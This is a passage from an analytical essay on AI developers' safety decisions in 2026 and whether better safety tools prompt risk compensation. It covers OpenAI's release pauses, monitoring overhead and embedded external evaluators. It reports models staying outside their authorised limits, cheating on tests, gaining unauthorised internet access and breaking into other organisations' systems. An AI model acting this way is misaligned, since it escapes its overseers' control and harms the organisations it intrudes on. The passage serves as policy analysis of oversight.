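Between the two incidents and the restart, OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). According to a Wall Street Journal report, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

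| Date (2026) | OpenAI's decision | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Offers GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first | A request from the US government |
| July–August | Pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results |
| 7 August | Delays Astra | Astra's test results and OpenAI's own rule |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest training run | New security requirements |
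| 3 September | Releases Astra | New safeguards |
| September | Pauses training of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access |
| Late September | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results, soon after two incidents |
| 1 October | Resumes training | Repaired flaws and blocked internet access |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). In the other rows, every slowdown followed a bad test result or an incident, and every restart followed better safeguards. A release rule should work this way, so the restarts alone aren't a sign of excessive risk-taking. It matters more whether the company went back to its old plans or to bolder ones. OpenAI had planned the large training run before the pause and restarted it under stricter security, which made the run safer than originally planned. There is no public sign that feeling safer also led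 OpenAI to make the run bigger.

OpenAI appears to have raised its standard when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It based its test of cheating on the Hugging Face incident, after it had launched Sol, so Sol never had to pass it. Astra did much better than Sol on that test, and OpenAI then withheld the next version over a similar failing. The incident probably did more to raise the standard than any new tool, but OpenAI still needed the tests to find out which model fell short. It's also possible that the company would have waited anyway to avoid a third embarrassing incident within a few months.

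An incident can also show that a developer wasn't using safety tools it already had. *Path to Astra* reports later tests in which the safeguards OpenAI already applied to its public products would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI admits in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

The company now does more safety work. Until July it monitored only the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involve tools and models at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

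A monitor that needs less computing power would speed up development even if OpenAI's attitude to risk stayed the same. With a fixed supply of computing power, cutting the monitor's overhead from 20% to 5% would let a developer run 14% more monitored work. The tool wouldn't have made any model more capable, and the developer wouldn't have decided to accept more danger, but an outside observer could easily mistake the extra speed for risk compensation.

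Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also revising the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic made its policy less binding six months earlier, without any incident of this size. Both companies can raise or lower the maximum risk they accept, and the events of 2026 suggest that they lower it after accidents and raise it under competition.

### Matching a rival's safety practice

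On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators count as a safety tool if they find dangers that the developer missed. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

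Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR this kind of access by 15 October, and that METR would publish its assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the assessors credible and the work valuable, but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

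Even if OpenAI's pledge only partly matches Anthropic's, it shows that rivals can push each other towards more safety work. OpenAI doesn't seem to have made the pledge because of a new safety tool. Anthropic had made its promise first, and both companies had recently admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's earlier use of outside testers, so the pledge extended an existing practice.

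Public pressure continued after the pledges. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep control over what they publish and have no other significant business with the companies. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, doesn't obviously meet the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The companies also keep considerable control over what the evaluators can see and make public.

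It is unclear how welcome outside evaluators are at OpenAI. The company dismissed three employees in the autumn, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with the evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If staff become afraid to talk to evaluators, a developer could formally adopt a rival's safety practice but get much less protection from it.

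### The missing case

There is no publicly documented case of an AI developer adopting a rival's safety method and then changing its release date or safety effort as a result. Such a case would be the best direct evidence on what happens when developers give safety tools to competitors, so the lack of one leaves a large gap in the evidence.

Training on human feedback is the closest precedent in scale to giving rival developers better safety tools, since competing developers all adopted it. But Google and others adopted it while also reacting to ChatGPT's success. Their release dates can't show whether they hurried because they felt safer, because the method improved their products, or because OpenAI was taking their customers.

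In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, so the findings came too late to affect when those models were released. Developers also exchange more general help. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI describes working with other leading developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on shared accounts of likely threats and good practice. Nobody has reported whether any member changed what it did as a result.

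OpenAI's agreements with evaluators are the closest match in kind, but the new evaluators can't have caused the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI shelved the model in September, weeks before it signed the agreements. The evaluators may affect later releases.

There is just as little evidence of crowding out. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two researchers who became less worried as alignment methods improved. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative research on keeping AI under human control. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Others quoted in the article, including Jan Leike of Anthropic, think the hardest problems will come with systems smarter than people. Garriga-Alonso's decision is what crowding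 out would look like in one person's career, but neither he nor Dalrymple set an AI company's safety budget.

Companies have little reason to publish evidence of how they responded to better safety methods. A developer that sped up after receiving a competitor's method would probably not say so, and one that cut its safety team would give another reason. Evaluators embedded at a developer might be able to find out by recording its planned release date, computing budget and safety staff before it received a rival's method, then checking them again six months later. They would need the developer's permission to publish what they found.
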